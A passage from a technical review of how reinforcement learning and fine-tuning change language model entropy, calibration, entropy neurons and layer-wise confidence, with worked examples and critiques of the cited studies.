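| the | 0.1 | +0.015 |

The three changes cancel, as they must, because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities alone.

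A reinforcement learning update moves all the logits at once. When the model samples token $k$, the update adds $\alpha A (1 - p_k)$ to that token's logit and subtracts $\alpha A p_i$ from each of the others. Here $\alpha$ is a small step size and $A$ is the advantage, the name for the score that GRPO gives an answer relative to its group. With $S_i = p_i(\log p_i + H)$, the change becomes

$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha A \Big( S_k - \sum_i p_i S_i \Big).$$

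In the example, entropy changes by $-0.14\alpha A$ when the sampled token is "Rome", $+0.33\alpha A$ when it is "a" and $+0.32\alpha A$ when it is "the". A negative advantage reverses the signs. The model samples "Rome" 70% of the time, "a" 20% and "the" 10%, so if every sampled token got the same advantage, the changes in entropy would again cancel on average, to first order. Entropy falls when more likely tokens also get higher advantages.

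Suppose that answers starting with the 0.7 token are right 80% of the time, and answers starting with either of the others 40% of the time. The average reward is 0.68, so the advantages are +0.12 and −0.28, and the expected change in entropy is −0.039$\alpha$. If the success rates are swapped, the change is +0.039$\alpha$. Entropy therefore falls from the start when the model's most likely token usually leads to a right answer. When that token usually leads to a wrong answer, entropy rises at first, then falls as a better token gains most of the probability.

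The same formula applies to supervised fine-tuning if $A$ is 1 and $k$ is the next token of the training text. Training on text drawn from the model's own distribution would leave entropy unchanged on average. Training on text that contains mostly the model's most probable tokens lowers entropy, which fits the results from Olmo 3's two teachers and from the one-word answers.

The formula simplifies by treating the logits at each position as if they could move independently. In a real network they depend on shared weights, so an update at one position also changes the logits at others. The approximation is still fairly accurate. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) derived the same expression and found that its predictions closely matched the measured changes in entropy during training. A small fraction of the updates accounted for a large share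 of the total effect.

In another experiment, models trained on only the updates that should raise entropy kept producing varied outputs but learned less from the reward. When models were trained on only the updates that should lower entropy, reward rose quickly at first, but entropy shrank and the models explored less later on.

### Entropy collapse during RLVR

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy fell sharply early in many reinforcement learning runs that did nothing to prevent it. The runs covered 11 open models from four families and used no KL penalty. According to a 2025 summary on Leon Ericsson's blog, entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, while the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance.

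Cui and colleagues fitted the relationship between performance $R$ and entropy with

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

Since $e^H$ is the effective number of tokens, performance rises in proportion to each reduction in that number. Going from 1.6 effective tokens to 1.3 adds $0.3a$. At zero entropy, one token remains and performance reaches its ceiling of $b-a$. The group's explanation matches the worked example. The covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit stayed mostly positive throughout training.

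The fit describes how performance and entropy change together within such runs, and it does not let us reliably infer an arbitrary model's accuracy from its entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several RLVR methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the methods' accuracy did not follow the same order as their entropy. GTPO reduced entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the 7B model solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test, when it always chose the most probable token. DAPO did best on that measure, at 77.2%. But its pass@64 was 92.6%, lower than the 94.8% and 94.0% of two other methods, so the ranking also depends on the number of attempts.

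The collapse may also affect fewer kinds of task than it appears from training curves, which usually show entropy on answers to the training problems. In the Olmo 3 comparison, reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model preserved 93% of its diversity in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks that included summaries and stories. For the Instruct version, the reinforcement learning stage lowered diversity by 37% of the base model's level on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but by only 5% of that level on average across all tasks.

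### The minority of uncertain tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens of reasoning about competition mathematics. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth were above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning could go in several directions. The low-entropy tokens were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of formulas.

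To see how training changes this pattern, the group trained the Qwen3-14B base model with DAPO, then ran earlier checkpoints over answers written by the final model. When they compared the 20% of positions with the highest entropy in the base and final models, 86.7% were the same, against 20% expected by chance. Training mostly changed entropy at positions where it was already high, and tended to raise it there.

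This conflicts with an argument by Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues that GRPO should remove entropy fastest at exactly these forks, because the choice of approach decides whether an answer is rewarded. They offer this as intuition, not as a measurement. Wang, Yu and colleagues did measure it, but only on text that the trained model had written, and with DAPO, which has a rule that favours unlikely tokens. Both accounts could be right for different algorithms. Repeating the fixed-text measurement with ordinary GRPO would settle that.

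In a second experiment, Wang, Yu and colleagues updated the model using only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 45.6% with all tokens to 56.7%, while Qwen3-8B gained less than one point. Training on the other four fifths worked badly. When the model samples a token with a probability of 0.999, the update to its logit is at most a thousandth of the step size, so the model learns little from near-certain positions. This helps explain the poor result, but it is harder to explain in the same way why the high-entropy tokens alone worked better than all tokens. The group suggests that training on the low-entropy tokens reduces exploration, and overall entropy did stay higher when they were excluded.

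### How algorithms and rounding affect the collapse

GRPO and similar algorithms sample a batch of answers and then update the model several times on that batch. They divide each token's current probability by its probability when it was sampled. They stop reinforcing the token once this ratio exceeds an upper limit, typically 1.2, and stop suppressing it once the ratio falls below a lower limit, typically 0.8.

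The upper limit mostly restrains unlikely tokens. A token with probability 0.01 reaches a ratio of 1.2 when its probability rises to 0.012, but a token with probability 0.9 can never reach that ratio, because its probability would have to be 1.08. Since reinforcing unlikely tokens raises entropy, the limit tends to hold entropy down. DAPO therefore raises the limit to 1.28. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested each limit on mathematics problems. Removing the upper limit raised entropy, and removing the lower one reduced it.

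*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithms on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, using competition mathematics and AppWorld, in which the model completes tasks by operating software. Training with GRPO reduced entropy by nearly 90%. Entropy fell considerably less with RLOO, which makes only one update from each batch, with DAPO, and with GSPO, which applies the limits to whole answers.

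The same group traced part of the collapse to rounding. Training software often stores numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16. Between −4 and −8, where the log-probabilities of fairly unlikely tokens lie, BF16 can only represent steps of 1/32. Rounding both log-probabilities can therefore put the ratio off by about 3%. The ratio comes out too high on average, because the exponential turns an upward error into a larger change than an equal downward error. Tokens then hit the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which is the reverse of DAPO's adjustment.

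Petrenko and colleagues computed the ratios in full precision and switched training to FP16, another 16-bit format with finer steps. When they trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld with DAPO, entropy collapsed before these changes and rose rapidly after them. Some of the collapse in earlier papers may therefore come from the software rather than the algorithms being tested.

Developers can also control entropy directly. The traditional way is to add a bonus for high entropy to the reward. Wang, Yu and colleagues object that this also makes the model less certain at positions where only one token makes sense. More recent methods are more selective:

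- Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, find the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. The first ignores some of them during the update, and the second applies a KL penalty to them.
- Wang, Xie and colleagues skip tokens whose $S_k$ is far from the average of the batch.
- REPO, from Petrenko and colleagues, gives unlikely tokens a higher advantage and likely ones a lower advantage. It doubles or halves the strength of this correction depending on whether entropy is below or above its starting level.
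- ADAPO, also from Petrenko and colleagues, keeps DAPO's lower limit and moves the upper one between 1.2 and 1.32.

Several of these methods also raise accuracy. Cui and colleagues' methods improved on GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7B model and 6.4% for a 32B model, according to the *Recipe* page on the entropy mechanism in the documentation of verl, a training library. But the methods can also fail. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the accuracy of a 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit.

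Petrenko and colleagues found that entropy during training predicted accuracy better than entropy at the end. Runs whose entropy stayed higher throughout usually scored better, especially on AppWorld, while a difference in only the last few steps hardly mattered. This is a correlation across runs, but a follow-up experiment supports exploration as the explanation. When the group trained models on one task and then the other, models first trained with GRPO learned the second task much less well than those first trained with DAPO or REPO.

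### Confidence and calibration

A fall in entropy is harmless if accuracy rises to match. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that pretrained models are generally well calibrated for the next token, and that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration.

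Next-token probabilities are a poor guide to a model's confidence in an answer when that answer can start in several ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore samples many answers to each question at temperature 1, groups those with the same meaning, and takes the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The paper tests Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama-family models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not reliably when they reasoned step by step. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated in any of these styles.

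The proposed explanation starts from the pretraining objective. If a model assigns its answers 70% probability but only 60% are right, it could predict text better by lowering that probability, so pretraining should remove the error. This works only if the model can tell in advance which answer it is likely to give, which is harder when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning.

A reward for correct answers pushes a model towards always giving the most likely answer, rather than matching its probabilities to the evidence. Suppose the evidence makes answer A right with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. A model that samples in those proportions is right 52% of the time, while one that always answers A is right 60% of the time. The reward favours the second model, which has zero entropy and 100% confidence in its answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a second reward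 that is highest when the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. This improved calibration compared with ordinary RLVR, so the overconfidence comes from the usual reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### When a higher temperature stops helping

If post-training only sharpened the final distribution, a higher sampling temperature should undo its effect. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues tested this by sampling answers from models at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with up to 16 attempts per question. They summarised each model's results as one slope, the average change in accuracy with temperature across pass@1 to pass@16.

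Accuracy rose with temperature for Qwen3-4B-Instruct but fell for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which had additional reinforcement learning for reasoning. Higher temperatures also helped two older reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, but not the newer MiMo-7B-RL. At a temperature of 1, the earlier models still improved, while the newer reasoning models became much worse. At a temperature of 2, all of the models mostly failed to finish an answer.

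Tan and colleagues attribute this to a collapsed final distribution and contrast it with the higher entropy of the intermediate layers. Their explanation is plausible given how temperature changes token probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, the less likely token has a probability of 0.02% at a temperature of 0.1 and about 20% at 0.6. If they start at 0.99 and 0.01, the less likely token has a probability of only 0.05% even at 0.6.

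But the Thinking model's answers still varied. At temperature 0.6, it solved 76% of the 2024 AIME problems per attempt (pass@1) and 90% at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16). Its answers averaged about 12,000 tokens, so even a 0.05% chance per token of sampling something other than the most likely token would produce about six such tokens per answer. The model also had little room to improve on the easier tests, with a pass@16 of 97% on GSM8K and 99% on MATH-500. Because the slope averages over all numbers of attempts, a loss at pass@1 can hide a gain at pass@16.

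An experiment by Wang, Yu and colleagues suggests another reason why higher temperatures could fail, even if reinforcement learning had not reduced the entropy at uncertain positions. They ran Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, with one temperature for the fifth of positions with the highest entropy and another for the rest. Moderately raising the temperature at the high-entropy positions improved accuracy on AIME problems. Raising it at the other positions gave much worse results and could turn the output into nonsense. An ordinary temperature setting applies to every position, so in a long answer, errors at near-certain positions could outweigh the benefit of more variety at uncertain ones.

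Neither Qwen3-4B model is a base model, and they differ by more than one stage of reinforcement learning, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that stage. A better test would compare checkpoints from just before and after it, raising the temperature only at each checkpoint's uncertain positions.

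## Which parts of the network set the final confidence, and does post-training change them?

The sampling temperature changes a distribution's entropy but not the ranking of its tokens. A few neurons in a model's last layer, called entropy neurons, have nearly the same effect. They are an obvious possible cause of post-trained models' confidence.

### How entropy neurons work

A feed-forward module contains a long vector, and each entry is a neuron. The entry's value, called the neuron's activation, depends on the text. The module multiplies each activation by a fixed vector, called the neuron's output weights, and adds the result to the residual stream.

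In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. Weight decay should have shrunk such large weights unless they help the model predict text.

The explanation involves both the unembedding and the final normalisation. GPT-2 Small's unembedding turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, so every direction of the hidden vector could plausibly matter. But when the group ranked the directions by how strongly the unembedding responds to them, the last dozen or so had almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions, and they change the output in four steps:

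1. The neuron adds a vector $v$ that the unembedding nearly ignores.
2. The hidden vector gets longer, but the part that determines the logits, $u$, stays the same.
3. The final normalisation divides the whole vector by its size, which shrinks $u$.
4. All the logits shrink by the same factor, so the distribution becomes flatter.

If $v$ is at right angles to $u$ and the vector has $d$ entries, the logits after RMSNorm are

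$$z \approx \sqrt{d}\,\frac{W_U u}{\sqrt{\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2}}.$$

Suppose $u$ has length 4 and $v$ has length 3. The whole vector then has length 5, so the logits shrink to four fifths of their size, as they would at a temperature of 1.25. In the "Rome" example, the top token's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.63, and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 0.90 nats. The raw readout would not change, because it skips the normalisation. A neuron can also sharpen the distribution by cancelling a vector like $v$ that is already in the stream.

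Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by fixing a neuron's activation at its average and measuring how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated the measurement with the normalisation's divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor removed about 80% of entropy neurons' effect on prediction error in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma models. It made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

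The effect on ranking may therefore be larger in some models than in others. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied cases where the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Disabling entropy neurons made models switch between following the prompt and following their training more often than disabling random neurons did. A pure change of scale can't alter which token ranks first, so if the models always chose the top token, these switches must come from the neurons' other effects.

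In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism by removing the step it depends on. They replaced LayerNorm's divisor, which varies from token to token, with a constant, and fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work with this change. Disabling any of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the prediction error in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the modified model. The modified model was also overconfident, with a mean entropy of 2.53 nats, down from 2.86. Baroni and colleagues think this increase in confidence is too large to be caused only by the entropy neurons losing their effect.

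### Hedging on repeated text

Entropy neurons might benefit a model by limiting its confidence when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of text followed by an exact copy. Entropy fell during the copy, since the model could predict each token by looking back. When they kept one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average over the original 100 tokens, entropy fell by up to a further 70%. With phrases that recur naturally in web text, the drop was up to 20%.

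The neuron's activation depends on induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copy what came next. Disabling three of them brought the activation close to its level on the first pass. *INTRYGUE* (2026) also links induction heads to entropy neurons. It reports that disabling 30 entropy neurons lowered entropy on a question-answering dataset, while disabling random neurons changed almost nothing.

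Hedging like this increases the prediction error slightly when the model is right and reduces it much more when the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01. Raising the temperature to 1.25 changes these to about 0.975 and 0.025. The error then rises by only 0.015 nats if the more likely token is correct, but falls by 0.9 nats if the other one is. Pretraining therefore favours hedging whenever the model is wrong often enough, but training with a reward for correct answers may not.

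### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues found a second group of neurons in Pythia and GPT-2 models that change the logits directly. These token-frequency neurons raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. This moves the output distribution towards or away from the distribution of tokens in that text. One neuron in Pythia 410M moved the output closer to the training distribution by suppressing common tokens, which the model was already predicting too often.

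Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, trace this effect to a single direction in the space of hidden vectors. They split the final vector into a part along this direction and a remainder, which gives

$$p(w) \propto p_{\text{freq}}(w)^{\lambda} \, L(w).$$

Here $p_{\text{freq}}(w)$ is approximately the frequency of token $w$, $L(w)$ is the contribution of the context, and $\lambda$ measures how much the prediction relies on frequency. If "the" is 100 times as common as "Louvre", frequency multiplies the odds of "the" over "Louvre" by 100 when $\lambda$ is 1, by 10 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, and has no effect when $\lambda$ is 0. Changing $\lambda$ can therefore change the ranking of the tokens. Liu and colleagues argue that a neuron or attention head affects the model's reliance on frequency only to the extent that it writes along this direction.

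In Llama models, $\lambda$ fell as a passage supplied more context, but stayed high when the researchers shuffled the passage's tokens. Liu and colleagues report that reasoning models rely less on frequency than their base counterparts, so post-training may change this part of the computation. But lowering $\lambda$ can raise or lower entropy. If the context favours "Louvre" and frequency favours "the", reducing $\lambda$ from a high value first raises entropy by bringing the two tokens' probabilities closer together, then lowers it as "Louvre" becomes much more likely than "the".

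### Are the entropy neurons different after post-training?

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the entropy neurons of base models with those of their post-trained versions. In each model's last layer, they took the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights, and from these the ten whose direct effect varied least across the logits. Most of the ten were the same before and after:

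| Base model | Shared with the supervised fine-tuned model | Shared with the instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | not tested | 9 of 10 |

The shared neurons also had nearly the same weight statistics. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain why base and post-trained models differ in confidence.

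This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the comparison covers only the neurons' output weights. A neuron's effect also depends on its activation, which post-training can change by altering any earlier layer. If the neuron's activation in the example above falls to a third of its value, $v$ has length 1 instead of 3. The logits are then about 21% larger and the distribution is sharper, even though the output weights are identical.

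As a control, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium for 500 steps with its normalisation intact. The same three neurons still stood out by their weights, but disabling them had a much smaller effect than in the original model. Baroni and colleagues suspect that their training settings caused this, so other kinds of fine-tuning may not weaken the neurons' effect.

Measuring the hidden vectors before and after post-training would help show whether post-training makes a model more confident by reducing the activity of its entropy neurons. If it does, a smaller share of the vector's length should afterward lie in the directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. A more direct test would be to disable the same neurons in both versions of a model, on the same text, and compare the changes in entropy.

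Post-training may not need any special neurons to lower entropy. It could change $u$ so that the favoured token's logit is further above the others.

### Entropy on a model's own text

A post-trained model's confidence also depends on its input text, so it can't be determined from the weights alone. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web pages. These texts differ in author, subject and format, so they also ran more controlled comparisons.

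Five instruct models answered the same 20 questions, and each model was then run on all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, placing the text in the assistant's turn of a chat lowered entropy further. The base version had almost the same entropy on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's answers as on the other models' answers, so Llama's answers were not simply easier to predict.

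The gap between a model's entropy on other models' text and on its own was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the gap was absent in the base model and appeared after supervised fine-tuning, so it does not require reinforcement learning. At that stage, it appeared only in the assistant's turn. In the other formats, the model had higher entropy on its own text than on other models' text. After DPO, its own text had lower entropy in every format, and RLVR widened the gap.

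Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the gap as implicit recognition, meaning that the model detects that it wrote the text. A simpler explanation is that the text is familiar, because post-training makes a certain style of answer very likely and the model has learned to be confident when reading that style. This explanation fits another experiment, in which Llama wrote answers as one of eight characters and then read them as the same character or a different one. Entropy was lower when the characters matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that both the likelihood of the text and its familiarity from training matter.

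### How hidden vectors represent surprise and entropy

The same paper looks for a mechanism inside Llama 3.1 70B. The surprise of a token is $S = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token before it appeared. If the model samples at a temperature of 1, the average surprise equals the entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey sorted hidden vectors at layer 21 of 80 into bins by surprise, and separately by entropy and related quantities, then averaged the vectors in each bin. The averages formed ordered curves, so the hidden vectors contain information about these quantities.

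They then compared the directions of these averages in the base and instruct models, for eight quantities:

| Comparison | Cosine similarity at layer 21 |
|---|---|
| Both models on web text | 0.33 to 0.74 for seven quantities, 0.07 for one |
| Base model on web text, instruct model on its own chat answers | −0.06 to −0.38 |

When both models read web pages, most of the directions for entropy and surprise matched fairly well, so post-training had largely preserved the model's representations of them. In the second comparison, the average similarity stayed near zero across all 80 layers, but the two models were reading different kinds of text, so that result alone doesn't show that post-training replaced the representations.

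A further control used only the instruct model and kept the chat format fixed. The assistant's turns contained either the model's own answers or answers from a smaller Qwen model. The directions for the two kinds of text differed nearly as much as those in the second comparison, so the change depends mainly on whether the model wrote the text.

The model may still represent entropy the same way in chat answers and on web pages, because each average includes everything the tokens in a bin have in common. If high-entropy tokens mostly start sentences in chat answers but are mostly names on web pages, that difference alone will make the averages point in different directions. Matching the bins for token type and position would help rule out this explanation.

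It is also unclear how well the curves keep their shape. The paper's main text reports modest similarity values of 0.2 to 0.5, on a measure that ignores rotation and equals 1 for a perfect match. But its appendix reports values of at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities at layer 21.

### Changing surprise changes entropy

To test whether the network uses these representations, Asvin G. and Lindsey steered the model by adding a chosen vector to its hidden vectors as it ran. Steering towards the averages for entropy levels from 0 to 0.93 nats moved the output entropy by only 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text. If the representation controlled the output entropy, the shift should have been close to 0.93 nats. A hidden vector can therefore contain a good estimate of the output entropy even though that estimate has little influence on it.

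Steering along the surprise averages worked much better. Moving towards high surprise raised output entropy, and moving towards low surprise lowered it, by roughly the size of the change in surprise. However, the surprise test covered layers 0 to 39, while the entropy test covered only layers 4 to 20 and used larger steps. Using the same layers and step sizes for both would make the contrast more convincing.

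The link between surprise and entropy also appears without steering. Asvin G. and Lindsey took a fixed context with entropy $H$, added one token of known surprise $S$, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. The relative change was roughly

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \, \frac{S-H}{H} + \beta.$$

The sensitivity $a$ was similar in the base model on web text and in the instruct model, both on web text and in a chat. The constant $\beta$ was near zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat. For example, if $a$ is 0.2, a token with twice the expected surprise raises entropy by 20% when $\beta$ is zero but lowers it by 10% when $\beta$ is −0.3.

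Post-training therefore seems to preserve the response to surprise and add a general fall in entropy in chats. But the chat measurements came from the very start of an answer, where entropy tends to fall quickly anyway, while the web measurements came from ordinary passages. The base model was not tested on the chat prompts, so token position could explain part of the difference in $\beta$.

The model's response to surprise could also amplify a small increase in confidence. A likely token lowers the entropy of the next prediction, so the next token is more likely to be unsurprising too. At low sampling temperatures, entropy fell over the course of a text even in the base model. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training starts a similar cascade by making the model more confident in the assistant's turn. They do not know how surprise changes the output entropy. Repeating the steering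 experiment with the entropy neurons' activations frozen would show whether surprise acts partly through those neurons.

Earlier text can affect confidence in ways other than surprise. Given prompts such as "Think of a food", the instruct model chose the same topic far more consistently than the base model. When the researchers started the answer with a different topic, such as haggis, the instruct model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the prompt had asked about haggis, while the base model's was lower.

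The instruct model could often report that someone else had written the start of its answer, but this report did not depend on the surprise representation. When the researchers replaced the stored information about the user's prompt with information from another prompt, the report reversed. It did not change when they kept only the part of the replacement along the entropy and surprise directions, but it reversed just as fully when they kept only the rest.

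## Does post-training change the layers below the final one?

Post-training usually narrows a model's final distribution. The change could come from the last few layers alone, or the layers beneath them could change too. Three groups have published entropy profiles that bear on this question: Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues; Tan, Wang and colleagues; and Meng, Xie and Chen, in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*. Their answers differ, and so do their measurements:

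| Source | Answer | Models | Readout | Text scored | Matched base model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues | The final layer is sharp, but the middle layers stay uncertain | Reasoning models, including Qwen3-4B-Thinking, MiMo-7B-RL and QwQ-32B | Raw, except at the last layer | Each model's own reasoning | No |
| Meng and colleagues | Entropy stays high until deeper layers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and others | Logit lens | Problems that the post-trained model solved and the base model missed | Yes |
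| Tan, Wang and colleagues | Almost nothing changes | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama models | Raw | Each model's own answers to mathematics problems | Only for Qwen |

### Uncertain middle layers

Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues call the middle layers of a reasoning model a "latent entropy reservoir". They argue that reinforcement learning has lowered the entropy of the final distribution, while the distributions at the layers below remain uncertain. They base this on each model's average entropy at each layer, measured over about a million tokens of its own reasoning.

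The word "retain" implies a comparison with an earlier state, but none of the models the group names is a base model, so the profiles don't show what post-training changed. Tan, Wang and colleagues did measure base models with a raw readout, and there too entropy was high in the early layers and close to zero at the end. A large gap between the middle and the end is therefore normal before post-training. Suppose a base model has an entropy of 8 nats in the middle and 0.9 at the output, and post-training lowers only the output, to 0.3. The gap is then 7.7 nats, but post-training accounts for only 0.6 of it.

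In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) used a different measurement and similarly found that a pattern that could be mistaken for an effect of reinforcement learning was already present in the base model. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that describe each hidden vector as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands, to map which features in two layers of Qwen3-1.7B are active together. A small set of features dominated the map after reinforcement learning with GRPO, but the base model's map was just as concentrated, with 1% of the active features receiving 42.7% of the total weight.

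QwQ-32B does not fit the reservoir pattern because its entropy rises again at the last layer. Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues suggest this is because it had less reinforcement learning than later models. If so, a sharp fall at the end should be a sign of heavy reinforcement learning, but the raw entropy of the base version of Qwen3-4B, which has had none, also ends near zero. The change of readout at the last layer remains a possible cause.

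### A later fall in entropy

Meng and colleagues do compare post-trained models with their base versions. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, average entropy drops below 2.5 nats by layer 10. In the version trained with reinforcement learning, it stays above 5 nats until somewhere between layers 15 and 20. An entropy of 2.5 nats corresponds to about 12 equally likely tokens, and 5 nats to about 150. DeepSeek-Math-7B shows the same pattern with a smaller difference. The group concludes that base models lock in their predictions at shallow layers, while stronger reasoners deliberate for longer. (They call the fall across layers "entropy collapse", a term that usually means a fall in the output's entropy over the course of training.)

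The formula in the paper's main text leaves out the final normalisation, but according to the appendix, the measurements include it. The length of the hidden vectors is therefore not an obvious explanation.

The choice of problems is a more serious concern. The paper's full set of twelve plots covers only problems that the post-trained model solved and the base model missed, so it compares right answers with wrong ones as well as one model with another. The group's own data suggest that this matters, because right answers from a single base model tended to show a later fall in entropy than wrong ones. If one base model were run twice on every problem, and only the problems that the second run solved and the first missed were kept, the second run would on average show a later fall, even with no training between the two.

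This selection effect is probably too weak to explain the whole difference. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the later fall only about 60% of the time. But the base model's failures may also be unusual text. The base version of DeepSeek-Math-7B often fails to give an answer in the required format, and a model that starts repeating itself would produce easily predicted words. Plotting only the problems that both versions solved would address both concerns.

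Low entropy at layer 10 also doesn't show that a model has settled on its prediction, because a logit lens at that depth can put most of the probability on a token that isn't the top token at the final layer. To support the claim, the top tokens at layer 10 and the final layer would have to match more often in the base model than in the post-trained model.

### What collapse depth records

To summarise a profile in one number, Meng and colleagues define collapse depth. In a 28-layer model they check every fourth layer, and the collapse depth of token $t$ is the shallowest of these layers at which entropy is at or below 0.25 nats:

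$$d_t = \min\{\ell \in \{4, 8, \dots, 28\} : H_\ell(t) \le 0.25\}.$$

If no layer qualifies, the token gets the number of the last layer, 28. Dividing by 28 and averaging over the tokens gives a score for the whole answer. Three invented tokens show what the number captures:

| Entropy at layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | Collapse depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early dip | 0.2 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 4 |
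| Steady fall | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 24 |
| Never certain | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 28 |

The token with an early dip gets a 4 because the definition uses only the first crossing. If the grid started at layer 8, the same token would get a 28. Such dips are plausible, since Ali and colleagues found that small Llama models start with low entropy under the logit lens.

They may matter less in the Qwen and DeepSeek models that Meng and colleagues tested. Their sampling method uses collapse depth to help choose between candidate answers, and its results on three benchmarks were identical when the group left out layers 4 and 8. This evidence is indirect, because the method could keep choosing equally good answers even if many tokens' scores changed.

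A token whose entropy never falls to the threshold gets the same score as one whose entropy reaches it only at the last layer. A high average can therefore mean that entropy falls late or that it never falls far enough. Post-training usually lowers the final entropy, so fewer tokens should miss the threshold, and the average should fall. The group found a higher average after post-training, so tokens that miss the threshold can't explain the increase.

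A more robust measure would record the layer from which entropy stays at or below the threshold. For the early dip, that is layer 28. Reporting separately the share of tokens that never reach the threshold would distinguish them from tokens that reach it late.

### Evidence for little change

Tan, Wang and colleagues conclude that further training changes the profiles only marginally. They compare Qwen3-4B with its base version, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek made the distilled model by supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from a reasoning model, R1. The profiles look alike within each pair but differ between model families.

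Their Llama results are weaker evidence about post-training because they come from two OctoThinker models, which had extra pretraining but no post-training. The only standard Llama models the group lists are instruction-tuned, so the comparison has no original Llama base model.

The group gives no figure for how much the profiles differ, and a raw readout can hide a real difference. Suppose that at some layer, the base model's vector gives three tokens raw logits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, while the post-trained model's vector has the same length but gives 0.1, 0.05 and 0. Both distributions are almost uniform, and their entropies differ by less than 0.003 nats. If normalisation makes both vectors 20 times as long, the entropies become 0.44 nats for the base model and 0.83 nats for the post-trained model.

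Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, also found little change, using different measurements. They estimated each model's effective depth, roughly the share of its layers that do substantial new work. Their tests included skipping layers to see how later computation changed and tracking how quickly logit-lens predictions approach the output. They found no significant difference between the R1-Distill models and their base models. Effective depth was also about the same across tasks ranging from commonsense questions to competition mathematics, which counts against the idea that models use more of their layers on harder problems.

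These results cover supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning, not reinforcement learning. Effective depth is also a coarse measure, so two models could use the same share of their layers but have different entropy profiles in the middle layers.

### Which of the three answers conflict?

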